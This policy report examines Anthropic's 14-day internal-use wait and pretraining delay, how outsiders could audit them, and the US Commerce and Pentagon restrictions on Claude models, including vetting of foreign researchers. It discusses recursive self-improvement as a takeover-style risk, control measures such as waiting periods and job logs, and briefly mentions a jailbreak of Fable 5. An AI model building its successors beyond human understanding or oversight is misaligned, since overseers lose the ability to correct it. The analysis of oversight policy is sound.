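Suppose a lab finishes a better model every 60 days and adopts the 14-day wait. Its researchers then can't use the newest model for capabilities research for 14 of every 60 days, or 23 per cent of the time. If they get 80 per cent as much done with the older model, they lose a fifth of their output during those days, or about 5 per cent overall. If the next model is ready as soon as the research for it is done, the wait delays it by about three days.

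The loss grows quickly with the length of the wait. Under a 60-day wait, the next model is finished by the time researchers can use the current one, so they always work one generation behind. If each model does 80 per cent as much as its successor, they lose 20 per cent of their output. Under a 90-day wait they are one generation behind half the time and two generations behind the other half, so they lose 28 per cent on average. A lab that waited this long on its own would give its rivals a real advantage, but a 14-day wait loses very little.

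Anthropic's schedule may be faster than this. The Indian Express reported that the company completed training runs for three unreleased models in July, August to September, and September to October. If a frontier model arrived every 35 days, the 14-day wait would cover 40 per cent of its time as the newest model. But models that arrive so close together probably differ less. If the older model could do 90 per cent as much as the new one, the loss would be 4 per cent, about the same as before. The loss would be greatest after an unusually large jump in capability. If the older model could do only half as much as the new one, and they arrived 60 days apart, the lab would lose about 12 per cent.

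The wait can be useful even though it slows research only slightly. It gives people two weeks to study a model before it helps build the next one, and it gives safety researchers sole use of the best tool during that time. Two weeks may not be enough to discover a serious problem, since some faults may appear only when many copies of a model work together for a long time.

### Which work counts as safety work

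Anthropic exempts safety, security and alignment research from the wait. This is sensible because the wait is meant to help safety research catch up, and barring safety researchers from the best model would slow them down. Some tasks, however, serve both exempt and restricted research, which makes the exemption difficult to apply.

A researcher might use the new model to write a program that traces why another model gives wrong answers. The safety team can use that program to look for deception, and the training team can use it to improve the model's mathematics. Making a model follow instructions more faithfully is alignment work, but it also produces a better research assistant. The company can use a test of how well models do AI research to check whether it has crossed its threshold, and the training team can use the same test as a target. Even a more efficient misuse filter frees computer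 chips that the company can use for training.

Results can also move from one team to another. If the new model writes monitoring code on day three and a capabilities team copies it on day ten, nobody has obviously broken the rule, which covers research *aimed* at improving future models. At present Anthropic judges the aim, and it also decides which models advance the frontier and when their training has finished. The last decision matters because labs save many intermediate versions of a model, called checkpoints, and a late checkpoint may be almost as good as the final one.

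Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that Amodei does not say who would check that Anthropic waits the 14 days, record which jobs used the new model or publish that record, though he suggests an evaluator could judge what counts as safety work. The post, written by someone who works with coding agents, compares the wait to a file of instructions that an agent can ignore unless the software enforces it.

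A few weeks before the announcement, *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposed a wait that outsiders could check. The lab would send an auditor a hash of each checkpoint, a short fingerprint that matches only those exact weights, and the wait would start when the hash was filed. Until it ended, staff could use the checkpoint only for safety testing, a much narrower exemption than Anthropic's, which covers safety work in general. The rule would cover a whole family of models once any of its checkpoints was substantially more capable than the last model to finish its wait. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named checkpoint to deal with one incident, and a public body would then confirm or revoke the permission.

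This would establish when the wait began, but a hash cannot show that nobody used the model early. To check that, an auditor would need a log of every job run on the new model during the wait, with the time, the team, the stated purpose, the amount of computing power and where the results went. An evaluator inside the company could then check a random sample of the jobs labelled "safety" to see whether they were safety work. The log would be too sensitive to publish in full, but Anthropic could publish the totals and the number of disputed cases.

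Audited company-wide totals of computing use would also help. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) want AI companies to disclose how they divide their computing power between capabilities research, other research and customers, and an independent auditor to check the figures. If the computing power used for safety research jumped after every new model and fell back on day 15, the auditor would have good reason to ask what the work had been. Neither record would settle how to classify truly mixed tasks, but either would make it harder to relabel ordinary capabilities work as safety research.

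### Six weeks or three days

Amodei called the training delay "very substantial" because the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. But in modelling by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), who reports this estimate in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks it is slightly too low.

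The two judgements are compatible because they measure different things. Customers may well get the next Claude six weeks later than planned. But Anthropic's research continues in the meantime, and when pretraining starts in January it can presumably use whatever the researchers have found since November. Amodei acknowledges that the smaller-scale work will make up for part of the delay. If so, most of the safety benefit would come from what the company does in those six weeks, such as moving staff and repairing its systems, rather than from the later date.

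Under the same modelling, the 14-day wait matters more, provided that Anthropic keeps it up for as long as AI is speeding up AI research. Amodei has promised only an experiment. Lifland estimates that a wait kept up that long would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that it would delay superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, by 37 days. Both estimates use the AI Futures Project's model, so they do not independently confirm each other, and Lifland stresses how uncertain such numbers are.

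Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the offer so inadequate that he is nearly speechless. He had already compared Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows down when he ought to stop. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that the dangerous stage is six generations of Claude away. The waits would then delay research by less than 84 days in total, since they would not all hold it up for the full 14 days.

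### Who can confirm the dates

Anthropic had disclosed the training delay before the essay, in its share-offering filing of 26 October. It wrote that it had "recently" chosen to delay pretraining a new base model "for more than a month" to improve protection against theft of the weights. It listed the delay among the risks to investors, warning that safety measures could cost it revenue and slow its progress relative to competitors. Its shares began trading on 19 November, and eleven days later Amodei presented the delay to the public as a safety measure, with better alignment as an additional reason.

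Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see pretraining begin, and that Anthropic alone decides when it is ready. The blog accepts that Anthropic moved something, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The filing therefore rules out the most cynical reading, that the company invented the delay for the essay. But the filing gives no start date, so it cannot show that the delay lasted six weeks or that Anthropic would otherwise have been ready in November. Evaluators inside the company could perhaps confirm both from training plans and computer records.

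Tech Trenches also points out that the products on sale were not late. Claude Opus 5.5 came out ten days after Amodei's first essay on slowing down, and Fable 5.2 came out ten days before the shares were listed. The shares rose about 7 per cent on the morning of the second essay. An index provider was adding the stock that day, which forces some funds to buy it, so the rise is weak evidence of how investors viewed the essay. There is still little sign that investors expected the delay to hurt the company.

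### Amodei's case for a legal wait

Amodei wants a law that would make every frontier lab wait before using a new model for its own research, for perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and let a qualified agency extend the period considerably. He is worried about recursive self-improvement, in which models build their successors. Anthropic has used AI for small parts of this work for years. In the most extreme case, a model would build its successor with no human involvement or understanding, which he calls "dangerous and ill-advised for any AI company to do". Models cannot do this yet, but he thinks they may be able to soon. A waiting period would keep the process from running away, as a control rod does in a nuclear reactor.

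He gives two reasons for making it a law. Voluntary steps bind only the companies that take them, and "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution" (quoted in thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). The second reason applies to his own 14-day wait too. He also recommends a longer wait than he adopted, as one would expect from the economics of a race, since a lab loses no ground by waiting if its rivals must wait too. Google shows no sign of waiting. It has released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October, and one of its managers said in September that the company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement".

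Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of a video start-up, objects that the plan gives a kill switch to officials whom nobody has "aligned", and that rules written for labs with many lawyers let those labs shut out newcomers. The law would cover only companies at or near the frontier, so most small firms would be exempt, but a firm trying to catch up would bear the same costs with much less money.

It is also unclear how hard Anthropic will push for the waiting period. Amodei names no bill or sponsor for it. He writes that the government should be able to block both the release and the internal use of a model that poses an unacceptable risk. But Tech Trenches recalls that Politico reported in October on a draft bill Anthropic was promoting in Congress. Under that bill, only the Commerce Department could have acted, and to halt a model it would have had to show a federal judge that a disaster was imminent,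 with damage above $1 billion or at least 51 deaths or serious injuries.

Other critics think even the legal wait is too short. Gould and Bostock recall Amodei's argument that an extra year or two before critical capabilities arrive could greatly reduce the risk. In their results, a 60-day wait delays those capabilities by about four months, because researchers keep using a model only slightly behind the newest. Larsen and Dean estimate that capping capabilities research at 15 per cent of a company's computing power from January 2027 would produce a delay of about a year. Lifland favours such a cap and a longer wait, and thinks making the risk very small would take many years and an agreement with China.

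Amodei rejects a full pause because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He estimates that American labs are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. On the rough assumption that any delay in the arrival of superintelligence shortens this lead by the same amount, a 60-day wait that applied only in the United States would use up between a third and two-thirds of the lead.

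## Foreign researchers at US labs and the June 2026 access order

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the filtered and less filtered versions of one Anthropic model. The order initially made no exception for Anthropic's own foreign employees, but the department added one two weeks later. More than five months after the order, Dario Amodei argued that the government should be able to stop a lab from using a dangerous model internally, as the order had done for some of Anthropic's employees.

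### From the order to its withdrawal

Anthropic had released both models on 9 June, and Amazon's report of a jailbreak in Fable 5 alarmed officials. According to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), the administration tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, then turned to export law.

The letter to Anthropic from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, required a licence before any foreign national anywhere could have access to either model and threatened criminal and civil penalties, NewsTimes (2026) reported from a copy that Bloomberg had seen. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, Anthropic confirmed that the order covered its own foreign staff and complained that the letter gave no details of the danger. The company could not tell which users were foreign, so it switched both models off for every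 customer.

The June order may have covered employees deliberately. Officials had earlier suggested keeping foreign staff at US labs away from frontier models, but dropped the idea from an executive order after the industry objected, according to a report in The Information cited by Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*. The stated reason for the June order, the jailbreak, doesn't explain the ban on staff well, since barring them does nothing to repair Fable's filters. The ban would make more sense if officials feared that the model would reach China. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) says the government did worry that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China.

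Anthropic's technical staff then negotiated with the government almost daily. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes. The letter lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and for "Anthropic's foreign national employees". Semafor put the number of organisations at more than 100, and Lutnick could change the list at any time. The restrictions on Fable 5 stayed in place, so for four days foreign researchers at Anthropic could legally use Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, but needed a licence for Fable 5, the version meant for the public.

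Lutnick's letter gave a standing exemption to a whole category of people. In the passages that Axios and Semafor quote, he does not require anyone to vet the employees and does not explain why Anthropic needed them. He wrote only that "appropriate safeguards" were in place. The public learned of the exemption because journalists obtained the letter.

On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls altogether. According to Baran's *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic had agreed in return to look for and report security risks, work with the government on releasing current and future models, and disclose malicious use of Fable or Mythos. Commerce kept the right to bring back the licence requirement. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that the company had trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, and that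 it would give government testers earlier access to its models. None of the published terms concerns who may work on the models.

### Eighteen days inside Anthropic

Little is publicly known about how the work continued. Just Security reports that Anthropic cut off its foreign employees along with everyone else, but does not give their number. Anthropic's statements do not make clear whether its American staff kept using the two models. Some of them presumably did, because the company built and tested a new filter for Fable 5 during the shutdown, which would be hard to do without running the model.

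Foreign staff could still use older models such as Claude Opus 4.8. The letter named only two models, so read literally, it did not stop them from working on the next one. Anthropic finished training a newer model in July and was probably already working on it in June. If so, foreign researchers could have helped build that model while the order barred them from one that Anthropic had already sold to the public.

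Managers changed their explanations during the first week, and one employee asked colleagues whether anyone knew what to believe, according to New York Times reporting relayed by NDTV. A rumour spread that the order had locked out Andrej Karpathy, one of the company's best-known researchers. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Top AI Scientist Locked Out* repeats the rumour in its headline but explains in the text that his green card exempted him.

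The direct loss of research was probably small. If half of a lab's researchers are foreign nationals and each gets 80 per cent as much done with the previous model, the lab loses a tenth of its output, or a little under two days' work over 18 days. A permanent ban on all new models would be far more serious, since people who train a model have to run it. Albergotti (2026), in *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos*, thought it might even make frontier development illegal, given how many foreigners do the work. That seems too strong, because a lab could carry on with citizens and permanent residents, though it might be much weaker.

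Cisco and Dragos, a company that protects industrial systems, told Bloomberg that they still had access to Mythos Preview, Outlook Business reported. Lutnick's letter did not name this older model, which Anthropic had given to selected partners in April, so the two companies were neither breaking the order nor exempt from it. Anthropic told Enisa, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, that it would no longer get the access it had been promised, and it was unclear how Anthropic decided who could keep access.

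### When an answer counts as an export

The order rested on the deemed export, an old idea in US law. If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, the law treats this as an export to the country where that person most recently held citizenship or permanent residency. For example, if an engineer in Ohio shows a controlled turbine design to a Chinese colleague, that counts as exporting the design to China. US citizens and green-card holders do not count as foreign persons.

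The rule depends on a company knowing what information it holds. The turbine design exists as a file, so the company can decide once whether it is controlled and then restrict who opens it. A language model may write controlled instructions when somebody asks the right question, but the lab cannot classify that text in advance because it does not exist yet. By the time anybody can classify it, the person who asked has read it. Somebody can also get a controlled answer by accident, for instance while checking why a chemistry test keeps failing.

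A government could respond by controlling the model weights, which are the clearest case of technology in the legal sense. This would hardly affect customers, who never receive the weights, but it would affect foreign employees who handle them. Rozenshtein (2026) warned in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that such a control might shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government. Controlling individual answers would be more precise, but it has the timing problem just described. Commerce chose to control all access to the model, which avoids the timing problem by banning an enormous number of harmless uses along with a few dangerous ones.

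The order's legal basis is doubtful. The law firm Mayer Brown notes in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, published on Mondaq, that the department advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if nobody transfers the technology or source code. A bill in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests it did not already have that power. The letter also cited a rule about military intelligence in particular countries, such as China and Russia, but applied it to people from other countries too, including Britain and Brazil.

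The best argument for Commerce is that users can copy a model through distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* replies that the deemed-export rule excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a patient engineer can work back from it to the source code. If the possibility of reverse engineering doesn't make sharing object code a controlled release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make every conversation with a model a controlled release.

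Rozenshtein is more sympathetic and finds the legal framework at least plausible on its face. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, but the government withdrew the order a week later. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau in charge of export controls, told Congress in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to.

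### How much the labs depend on foreign researchers

Roughly 70 per cent of leading AI researchers based in the United States were born or educated abroad, as of July 2023. Just Security cites this figure from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University. It also cites the think tank MacroPolo's tracker of researchers who published at NeurIPS 2024 and other leading AI conferences. Of these researchers, 38 per cent had done their first degree in China, up from 29 per cent five years earlier. Among China-educated AI researchers, presumably only those in the tracker, 72 per cent worked at US institutions.

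These numbers measure dependence on immigration better than they measure how many researchers an order like the one in June would affect. The 70 per cent includes naturalised citizens, green-card holders and Americans who studied abroad, none of whom are foreign persons under export law. It also covers leading researchers in general, and the labs do not publish figures for their own staff. The share of staff a lab would have to lock out is therefore smaller, perhaps much smaller, but nobody outside the labs knows what it is.

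The labs act as if a large share of their researchers were foreign. OpenAI's chief strategy officer told staff that weekend that the company had argued forcefully with the government for hiring the best people from anywhere, according to *The AI Industry's Worst Fear Just Came True at Anthropic* (The State of AI, 2026). *Trump's immigration policy is so harmful to talent that Anthropic mentioned it* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that in October Anthropic listed immigration policy among the risks to its business. Both companies have an interest in saying this because they gain from a wide choice of recruits, but they are unlikely to be wrong about where their own researchers come from.

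Gary Marcus predicted that many Chinese-born researchers at US labs would decide to return to China because of the order (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). China actively recruits researchers through state programmes, so they would have somewhere to go. An 18-day order probably causes few researchers to leave, but someone deciding where to spend the next ten years may reasonably consider whether it could happen again.

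### The engineer who copied Google's files

The fear of theft has some basis. Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen, was a software engineer at Google who worked on the computer systems that train AI models. US prosecutors said that from May 2022 he copied confidential files into a notes program on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. Meanwhile he was negotiating with one Chinese start-up and founding another. During one trip to China, a colleague scanned his badge at a Google office so that he appeared to be at work. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets.

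Ding's case gives some evidence about which precautions work, though one case cannot show how common such theft is or whether foreigners commit more of it than citizens do. Ding needed the files for his job, so limiting staff to what their work requires would not have stopped him from opening them. A background check when Google hired him in 2019 could not have found business ties that he formed three years later. Google had records of the uploads but searched them only in December 2023, after learning that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of a start-up. Repeated checks on outside interests and having someone read the logs would have had a better chance of working than a ban based on nationality, which would also have excluded every innocent colleague from China.

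### A technology control plan

Makers of aircraft parts and computer chips have employed foreigners under the deemed-export rule for decades. They use technology control plans, which set out in writing who may see controlled technology and under what conditions. Just Security proposes that frontier labs adopt such plans, with stricter vetting where the possible damage is greater.

| What the employee can reach | Vetting | Who this might be |
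|---|---|---|
| Little or nothing that is sensitive | A check of immigration status and of government lists | A recruiter or an app designer |
| Unreleased models, or tests of cyber, biological, chemical and nuclear ability | A review of travel, contacts and business ties with certain countries | A researcher training the next model |
| Raw model weights, or the controls that switch off safeguards | A detailed questionnaire, including on foreign influence and money problems, and continuing checks | An engineer who looks after the servers that hold the weights |

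After sorting its staff in this way, the lab has to log what employees ask the model and what it answers. An aircraft company logs who opened which file, but at a lab this would miss the main risk, because the model can produce controlled information that nobody has stored.

Some work will still need a licence. Each application covers one foreign person and includes a résumé, which the government examines for signs that the technology might end up elsewhere. The employee has to stay away from the controlled work until the government decides, and it can attach conditions to an approval. Citizens of some partner countries can receive certain technology without a licence, but Chinese citizens have no comparable exception.

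Weapons technology comes under separate, stricter rules, and the US government's policy is to refuse licences that would give Chinese citizens access to it. Just Security concludes that labs may have to exclude Chinese citizens from tests that try to extract weapons information from a model, though not from work on models in general.

### An invented chemist

A hypothetical lab employs a chemist who is a Chinese citizen on a work visa. She tests whether an unreleased model could help a beginner make a nerve agent. She is the only person on the team who can tell whether a synthesis would work.

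The lab first checks her immigration status and finds that she is a foreign person under export law. Her tests put her in the middle row of the table, so someone reviews her contacts. She flies to Nanjing every winter to see her parents, and regular travel to China is one thing the review looks for. Her parents are retired teachers and she has no business there, so she passes.

She can now use the model, and the lab records every question and answer. Most of what she reads is ordinary textbook chemistry. If a planned test is likely to produce controlled industrial technology, such as details of specialised equipment, the lab applies for a licence in her name and gives the test to somebody else while she waits. The government would refuse a licence for the nerve agent itself, so a colleague with a US passport has to put questions about it to the model.

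She can still help to design the test from published literature, and she can see how many answers passed. But somebody has to read the answers to decide whether they pass, and her colleague can't do it reliably. The lab can train him, hire another chemist or ask a government laboratory to do the grading, but all of these take time. It can also accept worse grading, but then a rule meant to keep weapons knowledge from her makes the lab more likely to misjudge the model it is about to sell to millions of people.

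If her green card arrives the following month, she stops being a foreign person and the lab can put her back on the test, although her knowledge, her parents and her winter flights have not changed. The legal distinction is easy to apply, which is very useful to a personnel department, but it is a poor guide to risk.

### Vetting and employment law

California, where most frontier labs have their headquarters, restricts what employers can find out about employees in secret. If a lab hires an outside firm to investigate an employee, it must tell her what the investigation covers, get her written permission and let her ask for a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, an organisation that works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that these rules can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence, because they do not want to show a counterintelligence assessment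 to the employee it describes.

Just Security suggests two ways round this. Congress could override the state's procedures for a few defined sensitive jobs. Or the government could do the checking, keep the secret material and send the lab only a recommendation. Under a presidential memorandum issued a week before the Anthropic order, agencies may already offer AI companies help with vetting staff.

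The second suggestion requires labs to trust the government to judge their staff. Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon at the time, and it warned in its October share-offering filing that its views on AI policy could expose its employees to visa measures, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Flags Visa Risks Tied to Its AI Policy Advocacy* (2026). A company with that fear might not want the same government to decide which of its researchers are reliable. An employee who loses her access because of a secret recommendation would also find it very hard to challenge a mistake, which California's law is meant to let her do.

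The other objection is discrimination. US law generally forbids employers to discriminate by national origin, and a lab that found export rules a nuisance might quietly stop hiring Chinese applicants. Just Security argues that people's contacts and conduct should decide the outcome, not their nationality. This is clearly better than a ban, but people who grew up in China have more family and old friends there, so the review will still mostly affect them, however fairly the lab conducts it. A lab could reduce the unfairness by vetting everybody with the same access in the same way. That would also cover risks the deemed-export rule ignores, such as an American engineer with gambling debts.

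### China's limits on travel

China worries about losing the same kind of knowledge, but it restricts its researchers' travel rather than their work. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2025 that Chinese authorities were telling leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal confidential information. The following month, The Information reported that some employees of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek could not travel abroad freely and that its parent company was holding passports.

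Unlike the American approach, travel limits let the researcher keep full access to the models, so the employer's work does not slow down and nobody has to decide which answers are controlled. The burden falls on the researcher instead, and eventually on the country too if talented people avoid jobs that would keep them at home or leave before they become important enough to restrict. Travel limits also do not stop someone from sending files over the internet, as Ding did from his desk in California. A US lab could not lawfully copy the method, and its foreign staff have plenty of other employers to choose from.

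### If the chemist gets more access than the plan allows

Suppose the invented lab is a week from launch and the chemist's manager asks her to read just the twenty answers her colleague could not grade. The manager may believe, correctly, that this makes the model safer. The log records it if she opens the answers from her own account, but not if her colleague shows them to her on his screen.

The people most likely to notice are the colleague, who wants the test finished, and the lab's security team, which reports to executives who want the launch. The plan does call for an evaluation, but the lab would carry it out itself. The Commerce Department sees individual cases when a lab applies for a licence, and nobody applied for one here. Unless an employee complained or the lab reported it, the department would probably never find out.

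People notice too little access at once, because the test runs late and staff complain. A manager under pressure therefore hears about every problem caused by keeping to the plan, but almost nothing about the problems caused by making exceptions. To correct for this, the lab could have its system alert someone outside the project whenever an employee opens material above her level. Without an alert, records can go unread, as Google's records of Ding's uploads did for more than a year. The lab could also give an outside auditor a count of the exceptions and the reasons for them.

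## The Pentagon's exemptions for Claude after it banned the model

Three months before the Commerce Department restricted foreign access to Anthropic's newest models, the Pentagon banned its staff and contractors from using Claude in military work. The ban came after Anthropic refused to make an exception to its own rules for the Pentagon. The Pentagon's chief information officer gave staff and contractors 180 days to remove the model and offered exemptions for work that could not continue without it.

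### Two limits on military use

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and it was the first AI model on the military's classified networks. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Military users had a version called Claude Gov, whose terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. The terms had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon attacks without a human decision. According to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in one of Anthropic's later lawsuits, these limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used the model and had no technical way to enforce the terms.

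In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Dario Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible. In January Pete Hegseth, who heads what the administration now calls the Department of War, ordered officials to put the "all lawful uses" wording into every Pentagon contract for AI.

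Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave him three days to agree. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would either name the company a supply-chain risk, cutting it off from the Pentagon, its contractors and other agencies, or invoke the Defense Production Act. That law lets the government compel a company to supply what national defence needs. Hegseth was therefore threatening to treat Claude either as too dangerous to use or as something the Pentagon could not do without.

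Amodei refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave departments that relied on it six months to do so. Hegseth ordered the company to keep serving the Pentagon in the meantime. The United States and Israel attacked Iran the next day. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March.

Anthropic may have been willing to grant waivers. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, stated in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for permission to make an exception to one of its limits. Michael regarded this as a private company claiming an approval role in military operations, and he cited it as a reason for the designation. *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’* (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026) reported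 Amodei's reply that the limits covered broad areas of use, not operational decisions. Michael has a point, because an officer can't rely on permission he has to request by telephone mid-operation, but only Michael's account of the offer is public.

### Whether the ban was about safety

The Pentagon presented the ban as protection for its own operations. A military that relies on a model needs to know it will work, and a supplier with strong views on its use might train it to refuse. Michael also warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a battle. He cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Media reports that Anthropic submitted to the court identified the operation as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026).

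The America First Policy Institute, a think tank, filed a brief supporting the government. Its *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* argues that a supplier's ability to withhold or alter a critical technology, or attach conditions to it, can put operations at risk even if the supplier never plans sabotage.

Anthropic sees its two limits as the safety measure and the ban as punishment for defending them in public. Considerable evidence supports this view. The Pentagon had given the company a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and had raised no supply-chain concern before the dispute. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael e-mailed Amodei about the contract they were still negotiating and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Amodei had already told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to the operation its executive had asked about.

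The government later abandoned its most alarming claim, that Anthropic could alter Claude after the Pentagon had installed it. Anthropic cannot access an installed model, and the model does not change by itself. To change it, Anthropic would have to supply a new one, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers would test first. The government's lawyers conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model and argued instead that the government did not trust the company.

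The Pentagon therefore had reason to worry about depending on a supplier that sets its own conditions, but that worry justified changing supplier more than calling Anthropic a threat. The two limits also look less intolerable given how the Pentagon treated OpenAI, which announced a deal for classified work within hours of the ban. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* reports that OpenAI first accepted the Pentagon's terms and then hastily added protections against surveillance. Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" in a message to his staff, so the two companies' terms may have differed more than their descriptions suggest.

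### The memo of 6 March

Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, gave instructions for carrying out the ban in an internal memo dated 6 March, which CBS News revealed in *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. She gave senior leaders 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from all systems and networks, starting with those that support critical missions such as nuclear weapons and ballistic missile defence.

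*Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (Alper, 2026) described how a unit could keep Claude beyond the six-month ramp-down. Davies would consider exemptions only in "rare and extraordinary circumstances", for "mission-critical activities directly supporting national security operations where no viable alternative exists". The unit also had to submit a comprehensive plan for reducing the risk and get it approved.

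These exemptions are waivers in the strict sense. The Pentagon prioritised removing Claude from systems that support critical missions, but it also allowed exemptions only for mission-critical work, so the commanders with the most urgent duty to remove Claude also had the strongest case for keeping it.

The test then depended on what counted as a viable alternative. The military cannot use another company's model on a classified network until it has certified the system that uses the model. Joe Saunders, who runs a company that sells security software to the government, estimated in Military Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026) that recertification could take 12 to 18 months when a new system replaces an existing one. At that pace, no replacement would be ready within 180 days, and many units could truthfully have said they had no alternative. The Pentagon could avoid this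 only by certifying replacements much faster than usual.

### What contractors had to certify

The ban also covered contractors. Contracting officers had 30 days to notify them, and each company had to certify full compliance by the 180-day deadline. Franklin Turner, a government contracts lawyer, told Alper that most suppliers would find it really hard to certify that they had removed Anthropic from their entire supply chain. He expected "a flurry of waiver requests".

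A hypothetical company that sells the Pentagon a program for scheduling aircraft repairs could search its own accounts thoroughly and still not know whether its certificate is true. It can cancel its Claude subscription in an afternoon, but its programmers may have used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for a year without marking which lines the model wrote. The program also relies on open-source code from outside the company, some of which may have come from Anthropic. One of the company's suppliers may run a help desk on Claude through a cloud provider without mentioning it.

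Officials changed what the ban meant. Hegseth had announced on social media that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence. The government's lawyers later conceded that he had no authority to impose such a ban. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports that they also conceded in the California case that contractors could use Claude for other customers, and that the designation at issue there did not stop contractors from using it under a general licence to write software for a national security system.

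But Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and those assurances concerned only one. The other designation is still in force, and National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises defence contractors to check for both direct and indirect uses of Anthropic's technology. Large companies with several AI suppliers had less reason to worry, and Lockheed Martin expected minimal effects because it did not depend on any single one.

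### Taking Claude out of Maven

Maven was probably the hardest system to remove Claude from. It is the Pentagon's main platform for organising intelligence and selecting targets, and the software company Palantir operates it. Claude was one component of Maven. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official at Georgetown University, told Scientific American that the military used Claude more like a chatbot than an independent agent. Claude summarised information but had no connection to anything that could fire a weapon.

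A source close to Palantir told the magazine that swapping one model for another is simple. Maven's many prompts and workflows, which people had made with Claude Code, were harder to replace, because a prompt that gets a good answer from one model may get a poor one from another. Users had also learned where Claude tends to go wrong, and Kahn feared that they would keep checking for those mistakes while the new model made different ones. The ban could therefore make military systems less safe for a while, although its purpose was to protect them.

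In March, Military Times reported that some users were delaying the switch from Claude and others were preparing to return to it once the dispute ended. One official said staff were doing some of Claude's former tasks by hand in Microsoft Excel. A contractor called Claude the best model available and said xAI's Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question.

By September the official account was much more positive. Michael told reporters that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved to other models, that Maven had moved "months ago", and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) also quotes him as saying that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok far faster than either. Michael had led the fight with Anthropic, so he had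 good reason to describe the change as a success. Contractors who had built their tools on Claude also had reasons to complain. Still, a newer model may well have been better than the version of Claude that the military had in March.

In October, however, several people familiar with the matter told the BBC that the Pentagon had used Claude as recently as the previous week for research, analysis and intelligence gathering, and in military operations against Iran. They described it as a critical tool for sorting through huge quantities of information. A Pentagon official told the BBC that the department "has ceased the use of Anthropic products". MeriTalk, a publication on government technology, received the same statement.

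The two accounts could both be true if Maven switched from Claude early and other systems kept using it. But several of the BBC's sources said Maven was where Claude was embedded, and Kahn thought the time it took to remove Claude showed how painful such a separation can be. Nobody outside the department can check when the last system switched.

### A waiver or an overrun

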